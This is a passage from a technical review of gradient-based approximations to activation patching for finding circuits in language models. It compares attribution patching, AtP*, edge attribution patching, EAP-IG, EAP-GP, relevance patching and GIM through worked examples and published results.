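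A propagation rule that scores tokens well can still fail to score components correctly. A token usually affects the output partly through the values, so it can get a reasonable score even when the rule treats attention weights as constant. But an early head might affect the answer only by changing a later head's queries, which changes where the later head attends. If the rule treats attention weights as constant, the early head's score is zero for any patch difference, and a researcher who uses the scores as a filter would never check that head.

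## Attribution patching meets saturation and normalization errors, from 2023

Unlike the rules that hold attention weights constant, the plain gradient gives a score to a head that acts only through a later head's queries, but that score can be far too small. Researchers who compared attribution patching with exact patching found this error and several others, most of which resemble problems from the earlier work on saliency maps.

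### Nanda's early comparison

Nanda did the original work at Anthropic in February and March 2022, and Kramár and colleagues cite his post under that year. But the post probably appeared in the first half of 2023, because it discusses a circuit study from 2023 and Nanda republished part of it on LessWrong as *How to Think About Activation Patching* on 4 June 2023.

He compared estimated and exact effects on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The estimates were good for head outputs, queries, keys, values, attention weights and almost all whole-layer outputs. They were bad for the residual stream and the first MLP layer.

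One reason is the size of the patch relative to the stream, which matters because normalization divides by the stream's size. A patch to the entire stream is never small relative to it, and an early layer's output makes up much of the stream at that point. Nanda's further explanation for the first MLP layer was that later layers in GPT-2 small seem to use its output in place of the original token vectors. There are only about 50,000 possible tokens, so these vectors probably form separate points, and the slope at one point is a poor guide to the model's behaviour at another.

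He also expected saturation to cause errors. An attention weight close to 0 or 1 has a gradient near zero, as does a neuron whose GELU input is very negative. The estimate misses the effect of a patch that moves either one out of its flat region, and overestimates the effect if the patch moves it into one.

Nanda argued that attribution patching mostly fails where activation patching also fails. If a behaviour needs two features and the patch restores only one, both methods show nothing. An odd exception was the backup heads in GPT-2 small, which take over when a patch disables a head that copies the right name. The gradient doesn't capture this compensation over the full change in activation, so it may give the disabled head a high score even when the exact effect is small. Nanda saw some benefit in this inaccuracy, because the head does matter.

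### The normalization error

Nanda had expected estimates for the residual stream to be nearly perfect close to the last layer, where little computation remains. Normalization made them poor. If it divides a vector v by its length, the derivative is

(I − v̂v̂ᵀ) / |v|,

where I is the identity matrix and v̂ is v scaled to length 1. The gradient therefore ignores any part of the patch that points along v. The output of a single head is usually almost perpendicular to the rest of the stream, so little is lost. Two versions of the entire stream can differ a lot along v.

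Nanda suggested treating the divisor as a constant, the same remedy that Ali and colleagues had proposed for LRP. An invented example with y = x₂ / √(x₁² + x₂²) shows when it helps:

| Patch | Exact change in y | Gradient | Length held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) to (4, −3) | −1.2 | −0.77 | −1.2 |
| (4, 3) to (4.4, 3.3) | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |

The first patch rotates the vector without changing its length, so holding the divisor constant gives the exact answer. The second patch changes only the length, which has no effect on y, and only the gradient correctly gives a change of zero.

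Kramár and colleagues analysed the same simplified normalization. A constant divisor has the smaller error when the two vectors are more than 60 degrees apart, except in some cases where the second is more than twice as long. At smaller angles it often makes the estimate worse. They concluded that it would probably help with residual-stream patches but not with single heads or neurons, and left testing this to others. Relevance patching later used the constant divisor for smaller components too.

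### Edge attribution patching

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy applied the estimate to edges, the connections between components. Patching the edge from u to v changes u's output only in the input that v receives. The estimate is

score(u → v) = (a′ᵤ − aᵤ) · ∂M/∂(input of v).

The first factor depends only on u and the second only on v, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge. Exact patching would need a run for each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges.

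The older automated search, ACDC, uses activation patching to test edges and removes those with little effect. Syed and colleagues compared it with edge attribution patching on three tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out by hand. They ranked the edges by absolute score and, at each possible cutoff, counted how many of the edges kept were in the known circuit and how many were not. Edge attribution patching did best on two tasks. On the third, ACDC did better when it measured effects by KL divergence, a measure of how much the patched model's predictions differ from the unpatched model's. Syed and colleagues acknowledged that the handmade circuits are imperfect.

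The weak match with exact patching (R² = 0.27, with a slope of 0.531 for exact against estimated effects) comes from one of these tasks, completing the documentation of a Python function. The model has four attention layers and no MLPs, so GELU neurons can't be the cause. Attention and normalization are the main remaining possible causes.

Syed and colleagues examined the edge with the largest estimate by moving its activation gradually from one prompt's value to the other's. The logit difference rose steeply at first and then levelled off. The estimate was too high because it extrapolated from the steep gradient at the start. Other outlying edges had the same concave curve, and together these edges may account for part of the low slope. The same error occurs in the earlier example of y = min(1, x) for a move from 0 to 2.

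KL divergence causes a different problem for attribution patching. Before any patch, the divergence is zero, which is its minimum, so the gradient for every component is also zero. Baehrens and colleagues had described the same vanishing gradient at the peak of a class probability. Syed and colleagues avoided the problem by using metrics such as the logit difference. They also found that running ACDC on the edges selected by attribution patching improved the results on the Python task.

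### Recomputing the softmax

Kramár and colleagues looked for important components that attribution patching misses. They identified two causes of these misses, saturated attention and cancellation, and introduced AtP\*, a version that fixes both.

The invented attention head from the previous section had the values 3 and −1. If p is its attention weight on the first token, its output is 4p − 1. Suppose that the first token's match score is 6 higher than the second's on the base prompt, but 2 lower with the first token's key from the second prompt. The weight p falls from 0.998 to 0.12. The slope of the softmax at the starting point is almost zero, so the gradient misses nearly all of the effect:

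| Lead in match score | Exact change in output | Gradient | Softmax recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to −2 | −3.51 | −0.08 | −3.51 |
| −2 to 6 | 3.51 | 3.36 | 3.51 |

The repair calculates the change in the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what follows. For queries, it starts by running the model on both prompts and storing the queries from the second prompt and the keys from the base prompt. It matches these queries with these keys and applies the softmax, which gives the weights p′ that the head would have after the patch. The estimate is then

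(p′ − p) · ∂M/∂p,

where p now stands for all the attention weights of that query on the base prompt.

Keys take more work, because every query at the same or a later position uses them. The estimate for a key adds up the same product over all those queries. Doing this directly for every key in a prompt of T tokens takes a number of operations proportional to T³. But changing one match score rescales all the other weights by the same factor, so the change in the weights is

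Δp = [Δpₜ / (1 − pₜ)] × (eₜ − p),

where pₜ is the weight on the patched key and eₜ is a list with 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere. This reduces the work to the order of T². The repairs for all queries and keys together take less compute than two forward passes.

Like DeepLIFT, the softmax repair replaces a local slope with a finite difference. It does this at only one step, but more accurately, because it changes one query or key and keeps the others at their base values, as the exact patch does, whereas DeepLIFT would switch everything to the second prompt. Kramár and colleagues don't cite the DeepLIFT papers or draw the connection.

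The repair applies only to the softmax that a query or key enters directly. If an early head changes a later head's query, the early head's score still depends on the gradient through the later softmax, which may be saturated. Kramár and colleagues described a similar repair for edges that end at MLP neurons, in which the activation function is recomputed after estimating the change in its input. In their experiments on neurons, they instead patched the value after the activation function, so the estimate did not pass through that neuron's nonlinearity.

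### Cancellation and GradDrop

A component can affect the answer directly, by adding something to the residual stream that the final layer uses, and indirectly, by changing what later layers do. Suppose the direct effect is +1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient gets the direct effect right but makes the indirect effect 10% too large, the estimated total is 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

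GradDrop deals with this by repeating the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates:

score = (1 / (L − 1)) × Σₗ |δ · ∇M₋ₗ|,

where ∇M₋ₗ is the gradient with layer l blocked. The division is by L − 1 because blocking the component's own layer removes its whole effect, leaving only L − 1 useful estimates.

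Suppose the model in the example has 24 layers and the indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.0. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 22 gives 0.01 as before. The score is (1.0 + 0.22) / 23 = 0.053, about half the true effect but five times the original estimate. The score has no sign, so it can rank components but can't show whether they help or hurt the answer.

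GradDrop requires L extra backward passes, or about half that if the software reuses intermediate results. Kramár and colleagues checked whether cancellation explained the three worst errors that GradDrop corrected among the neurons of Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters. For two of these neurons, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median ratio of 0.77 for neurons with a direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so its error must have a different explanation, perhaps cancellation between two indirect effects.

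### How well the repairs worked

Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, using the log probability of the correct token as their metric. They counted the forward passes needed to find and confirm the components with the largest exact effects, including the compute used for the estimates. They compared attribution patching with patching components one by one in random order, and with patching groups of components and using the results to decide which ones to check.

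Plain attribution patching already needed much less compute than these alternatives, and the repairs improved it further. On a prompt pair about the countries of Barcelona and Beijing, many of the missed components were queries and keys whose patches greatly changed the attention weights. Recomputing the softmax fixed most of these errors. GradDrop corrected the estimates for some badly underestimated neurons, but its initial compute was wasted when there was little to correct. It also helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompt pairs, because cancellation depends on the pair. They therefore recommended both repairs for a single pair. For many pairs, they recommended only the softmax repair for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

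These results concern rankings, and Kramár and colleagues reported no evidence on how closely the sizes of the estimates match the exact effects. They also noted that AtP\* did notably worse on the indirect-object task with denoising than with noising, and could not explain why.

They added a way to check for components that the method still misses. A researcher patches random subsets of the components, typically 1% or 3% at a time, and compares the average effect of subsets that include a given component with the average effect of those that don't. A statistical test on this difference bounds how large any missed effect could plausibly be. The comparison is unbiased if components don't interact. If they interact in pairs, the bias is the subset fraction times the sum of the component's interactions, so smaller subsets reduce it.

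### Averaging gradients along a path

Nanda called integrated gradients his favourite gradient-based attribution method and said it transfers easily to internal activations, but he had not seen anyone use it to approximate patching. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov did so in 2024 with EAP-IG, which replaces the single gradient in edge attribution patching with the average gradient at several points on the straight line between the two prompts' activations.

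Researchers also applied gradient estimates to units smaller than heads and neurons. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) identified circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split a model's activations into many rarely active parts. Features outnumber neurons, but usually only the few that are active on a prompt can have an effect. Kramár and colleagues gave the example of an autoencoder with 10 to 20 active features per token for a layer of 500 neurons.

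Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, found that EAP-IG's gradient for one edge on the indirect-object task was close to zero on the first and last fifths of the straight integration path. They argued that these stretches distort the score and that a better path would avoid them.

Sampling a flat stretch is not an error in itself, though. Integrated gradients was exact for y = min(1, x) because it included the flat half of the line from 2 to 0. If every sampled point lay on the steep half, the average slope would be 1 and the score −2, twice the exact change. The problem in practice is more likely that there are too few points. EAP-IG used five steps in these experiments, so only two or three could fall where the gradient was informative.

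EAP-GP chooses its path by gradient descent. At each step it moves the activation in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to the output with the second prompt's activation:

γⱼ₊₁ = γⱼ − gⱼ / |gⱼ|, with gⱼ the gradient of |G(γⱼ) − G(a′)|².

Here γⱼ is the activation after j steps and G is the model's output. The score is the full patch difference times the average gradient of the metric over these points. A true path integral would instead multiply each gradient by the movement at that step. As a result, these scores, unlike those from integrated gradients, need not add up to the change in output. The method also needs a nonzero gradient to leave the flat region. At x = 2 in the example above, g is zero and gives no direction.

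Even so, Zhang and colleagues found better circuits with it. They kept about 2.5% of the edges in GPT-2 small, roughly 800, gave the others their values from the second prompt, and measured circuit faithfulness as a percentage of the gap between the model's performance on the two prompts:

| Task | Edge attribution patching | EAP-IG | EAP-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 56.9 | 62.5 | 80.1 |
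| Subject-verb agreement | 75.9 | 84.6 | 96.1 |
| Naming a word's category | 45.6 | 55.6 | 67.2 |
| Country of a capital | 60.5 | 91.6 | 93.7 |
| Gender bias | 90.1 | 91.0 | 91.1 |
| Later year | 96.4 | 99.5 | 99.0 |

The gains are large on three tasks and small or absent on the others. In another table in the paper, EAP-GP scores higher than EAP-IG on the last task, 99.8 to 97.6. On the indirect-object task, EAP-IG was slightly ahead when the circuit kept only 1% of the edges, and in GPT-2 XL, with about 2.4% of the edges, all three methods scored between 81 and 83. Some of the lowest scores for edge attribution patching also come from a later clean-up step. The method often selected heads with no incoming edges, and pruning these could leave the smallest circuits empty.

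On the indirect-object task, edge attribution patching took 12.6 seconds, EAP-IG 49.7 and EAP-GP 232.5. Zhang and colleagues write the EAP-IG formula as if each edge had its own path, which with enough steps would give the exact effect of patching that edge. But EAP-IG took only about four times as long as edge attribution patching, which is far too little time for 32,491 separate paths, so the edges must share paths. EAP-IG therefore has the errors that integrated gradients makes when components interact. The paper doesn't compare the edge scores with exact patching, so it is unclear whether the better circuits come from more accurate estimates.

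### Counterparts in earlier attribution research

| Earlier problem | Problem in patching | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| A saturated neuron has a gradient of zero | A saturated softmax hides the effect of a query or key | If two components back each other up, zero is the exact effect of patching either one |
| The gradient is zero at the peak of a class probability | The gradient of KL divergence is zero on the base prompt | The metric causes the problem for every component, so another metric removes it |
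| The slope at the start is steeper than the average slope | Concave edges receive scores that are too high | The match is close, but exact patching can correct the score |
| Positive and negative inputs cancel inside a neuron | A component's direct and indirect effects cancel | The first involves several inputs to one neuron, the second several routes from one component |
| Gradient-times-input scores sum to zero through normalization | Estimates for the whole residual stream are poor | A patch difference usually points only partly along the stream, so only part of it disappears |
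| Scores depend on an arbitrary reference | None | The second prompt is part of the experiment, so changing it also changes the exact effect |

The fourth match is the least useful in practice. Unlike GradDrop, DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule would not separate a component's direct path to the output from its path through a later layer.

The normalization problem has no real precedent in the convolutional image classifiers of 2013 to 2018. Batch normalization, the usual kind in those networks, uses fixed averages after training, so it is linear and a gradient describes it exactly. Ali and colleagues warned of the problem in their 2022 work on transformers.

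Vision's problem with noisy gradients may also have a counterpart in language models, but the evidence is thin. Adding samples to SmoothGrad improved the saliency map until it stopped changing, whereas taking more than five steps in EAP-GP sometimes made the circuit worse. Zhang and colleagues suggested that the gradient's direction becomes unstable near the end of the path, but they did not measure this.

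## Relevance patching: LRP rules in place of gradients, 2025

EAP-IG and EAP-GP try to improve on a single gradient by computing several. Relevance patching (RelP) uses one backward pass, as attribution patching does, but uses LRP rules to change the slopes within that pass. Its authors, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, include Nanda, who introduced attribution patching, and Eberle, who co-wrote Ali and colleagues' paper on LRP rules for transformers.

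### The calculation

In LRP, the relevance of a component is its activation a times a propagation coefficient ρ, which contains everything that the backward pass has carried down from the output:

R = a · ρ.

RelP multiplies the same coefficient by the patch difference instead:

RelP = (a′ − a) · ρ.

For each pair of prompts, the procedure is:

1. Run the base prompt and store every component's activation. Mark the quantities that the rules freeze, such as the divisor in each normalization, as constants for the backward pass. This doesn't change the model's outputs.
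2. Run the second prompt and store the activations again.
3. Run a backward pass from the logit difference on the base prompt. The modified gradient at each component is its ρ.
4. Multiply each component's patch difference by its ρ, entry by entry, and add up the products.

The final score is the average over all prompt pairs. The compute is the same as for attribution patching.

LRP's conservation property does not carry over to RelP scores. Activations times the coefficients ρ add up to the output, but patch differences times ρ need not add up to the change in output between the prompts, because ρ is computed from the base prompt alone. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues justify many of the rules by conservation, but conservation can't explain why RelP would predict a patch's effect well. RelP's accuracy depends on whether the quantities it freezes would have stayed about the same in the exact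 patching run.

### Rules for each model family

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list rules for every part of a transformer but use only some of them:

| Part of the model | GPT-2 and Pythia | Qwen2 and Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | divisor held constant | divisor held constant |
| Activation function | identity rule | identity rule |
| Linear layers | 0-rule | 0-rule |
| Gate in the MLP | no gate | half rule |
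| Attention | ordinary gradient | ordinary gradient |

The 0-rule gives linear layers their ordinary gradient, so in GPT-2 and Pythia, RelP differs from attribution patching only at the normalization divisor and the slope of the GELU. The 0-rule also keeps negative weights negative, which avoids the convergence that Sixt and colleagues found with the positive-only rule.

RelP keeps the ordinary gradient through attention, so it can still score a head that acts only through a later head's queries. However, it can also miss the same saturated queries and keys that attribution patching misses. Kramár and colleagues' softmax fix could probably be added to RelP, since it changes a different step, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not try this.

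The half rule is the hardest to justify for patching. For a small patch, it halves any effect that passes through a gated MLP. An effect that passes through three in a row shrinks to an eighth of its size, while a direct effect on the output keeps its full size. The rule can therefore change the ranking of components as well as the scale of their scores.

### A patch through RMSNorm

RMSNorm divides a vector x by r, the square root of the average of its squared entries. For x = (10, 0), the average of the squares is 50, so r is 7.07 and the output is (1.41, 0). A patch that changes x to (0, 10) changes the output to (0, 1.41).

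The gradient of the first output is zero at (10, 0), because increasing the first entry increases the divisor in proportion, and a tiny change in the second entry hardly changes the divisor. The gradient therefore predicts no change in the first output, but that output falls from 1.41 to 0. If r stays at 7.07, the first output is x₁ / 7.07, and lowering x₁ by 10 gives the correct fall of 1.41.

| Patch | Output | Exact change | Gradient | Divisor held constant |
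|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) to (0, 10) | first | −1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |
| | second | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (10, 0) to (20, 0) | first | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| | second | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the vector reverses the result for the first output. RMSNorm removes the change in length, so the output stays the same. The gradient predicts this correctly, but the frozen rule predicts that the output will double.

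If the patched vector x′ has divisor r′, the exact output is x′/r′, but the frozen rule predicts x′/r. If r′ is 10% larger than r, every entry of the predicted output is 10% too large.

That error can be serious for a small component. If a patch to one head makes the residual stream 1% longer, the normalization shrinks everything else in the stream by about 1%, including signals much larger than the head's own output. The gradient accounts for this shrinkage, but the frozen rule doesn't. This fits Kramár and colleagues' expectation that a constant divisor would help with residual-stream patches but not with single heads or neurons.

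### Correlations with exact patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with exact patching on the indirect-object task in eight models. They made 100 prompt pairs from three sentence templates, creating the second prompt in each pair by swapping only the giver and the recipient. The metric was the logit of the right name on the base prompt minus that of the right name on the second prompt.

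They patched the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs, and calculated the Pearson correlation between the estimates and the exact effects. In the table, AtP is attribution patching:

| Model | MLP, AtP | MLP, RelP | Attention, AtP | Attention, RelP | Residual stream, AtP | Residual stream, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
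| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

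RelP has the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The gains are largest for MLP outputs, where the average over the eight models rises from 0.48 to 0.93. In GPT-2 Large, the correlation rises from 0.006 to 0.956. The average rises from 0.61 to 0.84 for the residual stream and from 0.82 to 0.91 for attention outputs.

A single large error can bring a correlation close to zero even when the other estimates are good. Suppose five components have exact effects of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a method gets all of them right except the middle one, which it estimates at 20. The correlation is only 0.19. Something like this may have happened with the MLP outputs. In plots for GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-410M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues single out the first MLP layer as one where attribution patching is unreliable, and Nanda had found the same problem in GPT-2 Small. If so, much of the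 gain comes from correcting one layer. That is still useful, since a researcher can't know in advance which layer will have the large error.

RelP does worse than attribution patching only for attention outputs in GPT-2 Small, where the correlation falls from 0.979 to 0.962. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues overlook this result when they write that RelP consistently outperforms attribution patching. The drop is small and could be chance, but a real one would be plausible here. Attention outputs are usually small compared with the whole residual stream, and for small patches the ordinary gradient is often more accurate than a frozen divisor or a slope from zero.

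On Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the test, RelP's correlations with the exact effects are only 0.549 to 0.622, so its scores account for 30 to 39% of the variation in those effects (the squared correlations). The half rule can't be the whole explanation, because RelP used the same rules on Qwen2-0.5B and reached at least 0.922. In all three families with more than one model, the residual-stream correlation falls as the models get larger. This is discouraging because researchers most need a substitute for exact patching on large models.

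### Unresolved questions about the gains

The experiment doesn't show which rule is responsible, because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not remove the rules one at a time. For GPT-2 and Pythia, testing them separately would take only two more versions, one with just the frozen divisor and one with just the identity rule.

Some results hint that the normalization divisor matters most. When Ali and colleagues scored input words, most of their improvement came from the normalization rule. In GPT-2 Small, attribution patching was already accurate for attention outputs, even though their effects pass through many of the same later GELU neurons as the effects of MLP outputs. So the GELU slopes probably don't cause large errors for small patches, but they could for large ones, and the identity rule changes those slopes.

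All the correlations also come from one task, and its prompts may favour the frozen divisor. The two prompts are identical except for the swapped names, so the residual stream probably has about the same size in both, which is when freezing the divisor works best. A task whose two prompts produce residual streams of very different sizes would be a harder test.

Correlation also ignores the scale of the estimates, so the table doesn't show whether a RelP score of 2 means a change of about 2 in the logit difference. The comparison included only RelP and plain attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not report correlations for AtP\* or integrated gradients, or for single neurons, queries or keys.

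The relevance patching paper acknowledges that someone has to choose suitable rules for each architecture, whereas an ordinary gradient works on any model. It suggests that better rules for attention might increase the smaller gains there. Its list of rules includes one that holds attention weights constant, but the paper doesn't report how adding that rule changes the correlations.

### Circuits for subject-verb agreement

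Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used RelP to find circuits in Pythia-70M that choose between singular and plural verbs. They followed Marks and colleagues' work with sparse-autoencoder features and compared RelP with integrated gradients computed in ten steps.

The sentences had three structures. One was "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb must agree with "secretaries", not the closer noun. The researchers found the circuits on 300 examples and tested them on 100 others. They left the first third of each circuit out of the evaluation because early layers often respond to specific words, which may not appear in the test sentences.

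They measured circuit faithfulness and what they call completeness, which is how much of the behaviour remains when only the circuit is removed. This is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients. An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

RelP and integrated gradients found feature circuits of similar faithfulness, which is a good result for RelP because it needs one backward pass instead of ten. With either method, about 100 features were enough for most of the model's performance, whereas neuron circuits needed about 1,500 neurons for half of it. RelP did somewhat better for neuron circuits, and for feature circuits without the nodes that represent the autoencoders' errors in attention and MLP layers.

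Ten steps is fairly few for integrated gradients, though. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 to approximate the integral accurately, so more steps might have found better circuits. The experiment also doesn't compare any feature's score with its exact effect, so it provides little evidence about fidelity.

### Relevance patching on single neurons

The most extensive later use of RelP is in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026). They developed the same method at about the same time and adopted the name RelP. The one important difference is that their version also holds the attention weights constant.

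Many researchers build circuits from autoencoder features because they expect circuits of neurons to be too large. Arora and colleagues argued that neuron circuits had looked large partly because earlier comparisons took neurons to be the entries of the vector that an MLP adds to the residual stream. They instead used the values inside the MLP, after the activation function and before the last matrix. When they scored neurons with integrated gradients, this change made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

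The next experiment replaced integrated gradients with RelP. On subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which made neurons about as good as autoencoder features. This count treats a neuron as separate at each token position, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller. Integrated gradients took ten backward passes and needed more neurons to do as well. The final evaluation ran the original model without freezing any quantities, so the result doesn't depend on the LRP rules being accurate.

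They also scored the connections between neurons. The best version blocked the gradient through the MLP layers in between, so each score measured only the direct effect of one neuron on another. It reached more than 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 connections.

Arora and colleagues tested whether the neurons had understandable roles by asking the instruction-tuned version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. RelP selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Of the six interventions, only the one on the "state" group left the top answer unchanged. Across 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

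These interventions show that RelP can find influential neurons. They don't show that it finds them better than an ordinary gradient would, because the neuron experiments compare RelP only with integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues did make that comparison for whole attention heads and MLPs, on a collection of tasks called the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The score is the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 over many circuit sizes, so lower is better:

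| Task | Edge attribution patching | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (science questions) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (harder ones) | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Arora and colleagues call RelP the best-performing method on this benchmark, but on average it ties with the ordinary gradient. It has the sole top score on one task, and its scores are for the best of several variants. On components of this size, the large gains in correlation that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found don't seem to produce better circuits.

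RelP is now one of the standard options for finding circuits. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used it alongside EAP-IG on six tasks and five models, and the two methods often selected different components. When the circuits were made of neurons, switching off a task's own circuit reduced performance on that task far more than switching off another task's circuit did.

Other researchers still prefer the ordinary gradient. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of neurons that work together across ten million prompts. They scored each neuron by the absolute value of its activation times the gradient. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in one layer included 61 to 93% of the neurons that an earlier study had linked to four kinds of arithmetic question.

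Shilov and colleagues also compared eight ways of scoring neurons. They measured the share of prompts for which the resulting groups of neurons could explain the contribution of at least one layer. Activation times gradient reached 9.94%, the gradient alone 6.31% and the activation alone 2.72%. The comparison did not include RelP, so it remains unclear whether LRP rules improve on the plain gradient for single neurons.

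One of their groups is a real example of neurons that can compensate for one another. It has six neurons, which make the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". The researchers switched off all the other neurons in the same layers except a few that are almost always active, and then removed members of the group. Removing any one of the six left the predictions almost unchanged, with a KL divergence of 0.06 to 0.07 from the original. Removing all six raised it to 4.56. In this setting, even a perfect estimate of each neuron's individual effect would give all six a low score.

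### Frozen attention in attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, used similar freezing a few months before RelP, for a different reason. The researchers draw attribution graphs, which show how the parts of a model contribute to one answer. They replace the MLPs with a transcoder, an auxiliary network that reproduces the MLPs' outputs from rarely active features. Then they fix the attention weights and normalization divisors at their values on the prompt.

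The aim is to make the direct connections between features linear. Each connection's weight is the source feature's activation times a frozen gradient, and the weights of the connections into a feature add up exactly to its input. This is close to conservation in LRP, although Ameisen and colleagues relate freezing attention to earlier work on transformer circuits.

| Method | Normalization divisor | Attention weights | MLP |
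|---|---|---|---|
| RelP, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | constant | ordinary gradient | identity rule, half rule for gates |
| RelP, Arora and colleagues | constant | constant | identity rule, half rule for gates |
| Attribution graphs | constant | constant | transcoder features |

When attention weights are treated as constants, the scores show what information a head moves but not why it attends to a particular position. Ameisen and colleagues saw a possible example when a model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" had almost no influence in their graph. They suspected that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph can't show. Arora and colleagues' version of RelP has the same limitation.

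Ameisen and colleagues also add a correction for the transcoder's errors, so that the frozen model exactly reproduces the original's output on the prompt. They warn that this doesn't guarantee that the two models work in the same way, and compare the frozen model to a Taylor approximation, which is reliable only near one point. RelP also leaves the output on the base prompt unchanged, so the matching output is not evidence that RelP is accurate for a patch. To test their graphs, Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the original model and checked whether later features and the output responded as the graph predicted. The responses generally matched the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations.

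## Interaction-aware gradients for circuit localization, 2025 to 2026

RelP keeps the ordinary gradient through attention. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), which changes that gradient as well. GIM needs about the same compute as edge attribution patching because it uses its formula and replaces only the backward pass.

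It also has a different aim from attribution patching. Edin and colleagues wanted to estimate the effect of changing several interacting components together, because changing one at a time can hide the importance of components that back each other up.

### Attention self-repair

Self-repair happens when researchers disable one part of a model and other parts make up for the loss, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do. Edin and colleagues found a form of it inside single attention heads. When a head attends mainly to two tokens with nearly identical value vectors, a patch that lowers one token's attention score causes the softmax to shift weight to the other, so the head's output hardly changes.

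In this situation the gradient of the match score is close to zero. To see why, write x for the match scores, s for the attention weights and gₖ for the slope of the metric with respect to weight sₖ. Raising xⱼ raises its own weight at the rate sⱼ(1 − sⱼ) and lowers every other weight at the rate sⱼsₖ. The chain rule therefore gives

∂M/∂xⱼ = sⱼ(1 − sⱼ)gⱼ − Σₖ≠ⱼ sⱼsₖgₖ.

The weights add up to 1, so 1 − sⱼ is the sum of all the other weights. Substituting this sum gives

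∂M/∂xⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ).

Tokens with similar values have similar slopes g, so the differences between their slopes are close to zero. Tokens with different values can have very different slopes, but this head gives those tokens almost no weight, so sₖ is close to zero. Every term in the sum is therefore small, even if gⱼ is large.

To find out how common self-repair is, Edin and colleagues looked at the most influential 1% of attention weights. They counted a case as self-repair if at least two tokens had weights above 0.01 and the standard deviation of those tokens' slopes was less than a tenth of the mean. Inputs contained 65 to 1,200 such cases on average, depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, lowering the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of lowering each one alone.

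### A higher temperature in the backward pass

A softmax with temperature T divides the match scores by T before converting them to weights, so temperatures above 1 make the weights more equal. GIM runs the model normally but recomputes the softmax with T = 2 for the backward pass. Tokens with different values then have more weight in the sum, and the gradient grows.

As an invented example, a head attends to three tokens with match scores of 4, 4 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. The weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, and the output is 0.991. The table shows what happens when a patch lowers the first score to 0, and when it lowers both high scores to 0:

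| Method | First score alone | Both scores |
|---|---|---|
| Exact change in output | −0.009 | −0.324 |
| Ordinary gradient | −0.018 | −0.036 |
| Gradient with temperature 2 | −0.119 | −0.237 |

The last row uses the softened weights in the formula above. The result would be half as large if the software also divided by the temperature, as the exact derivative requires.

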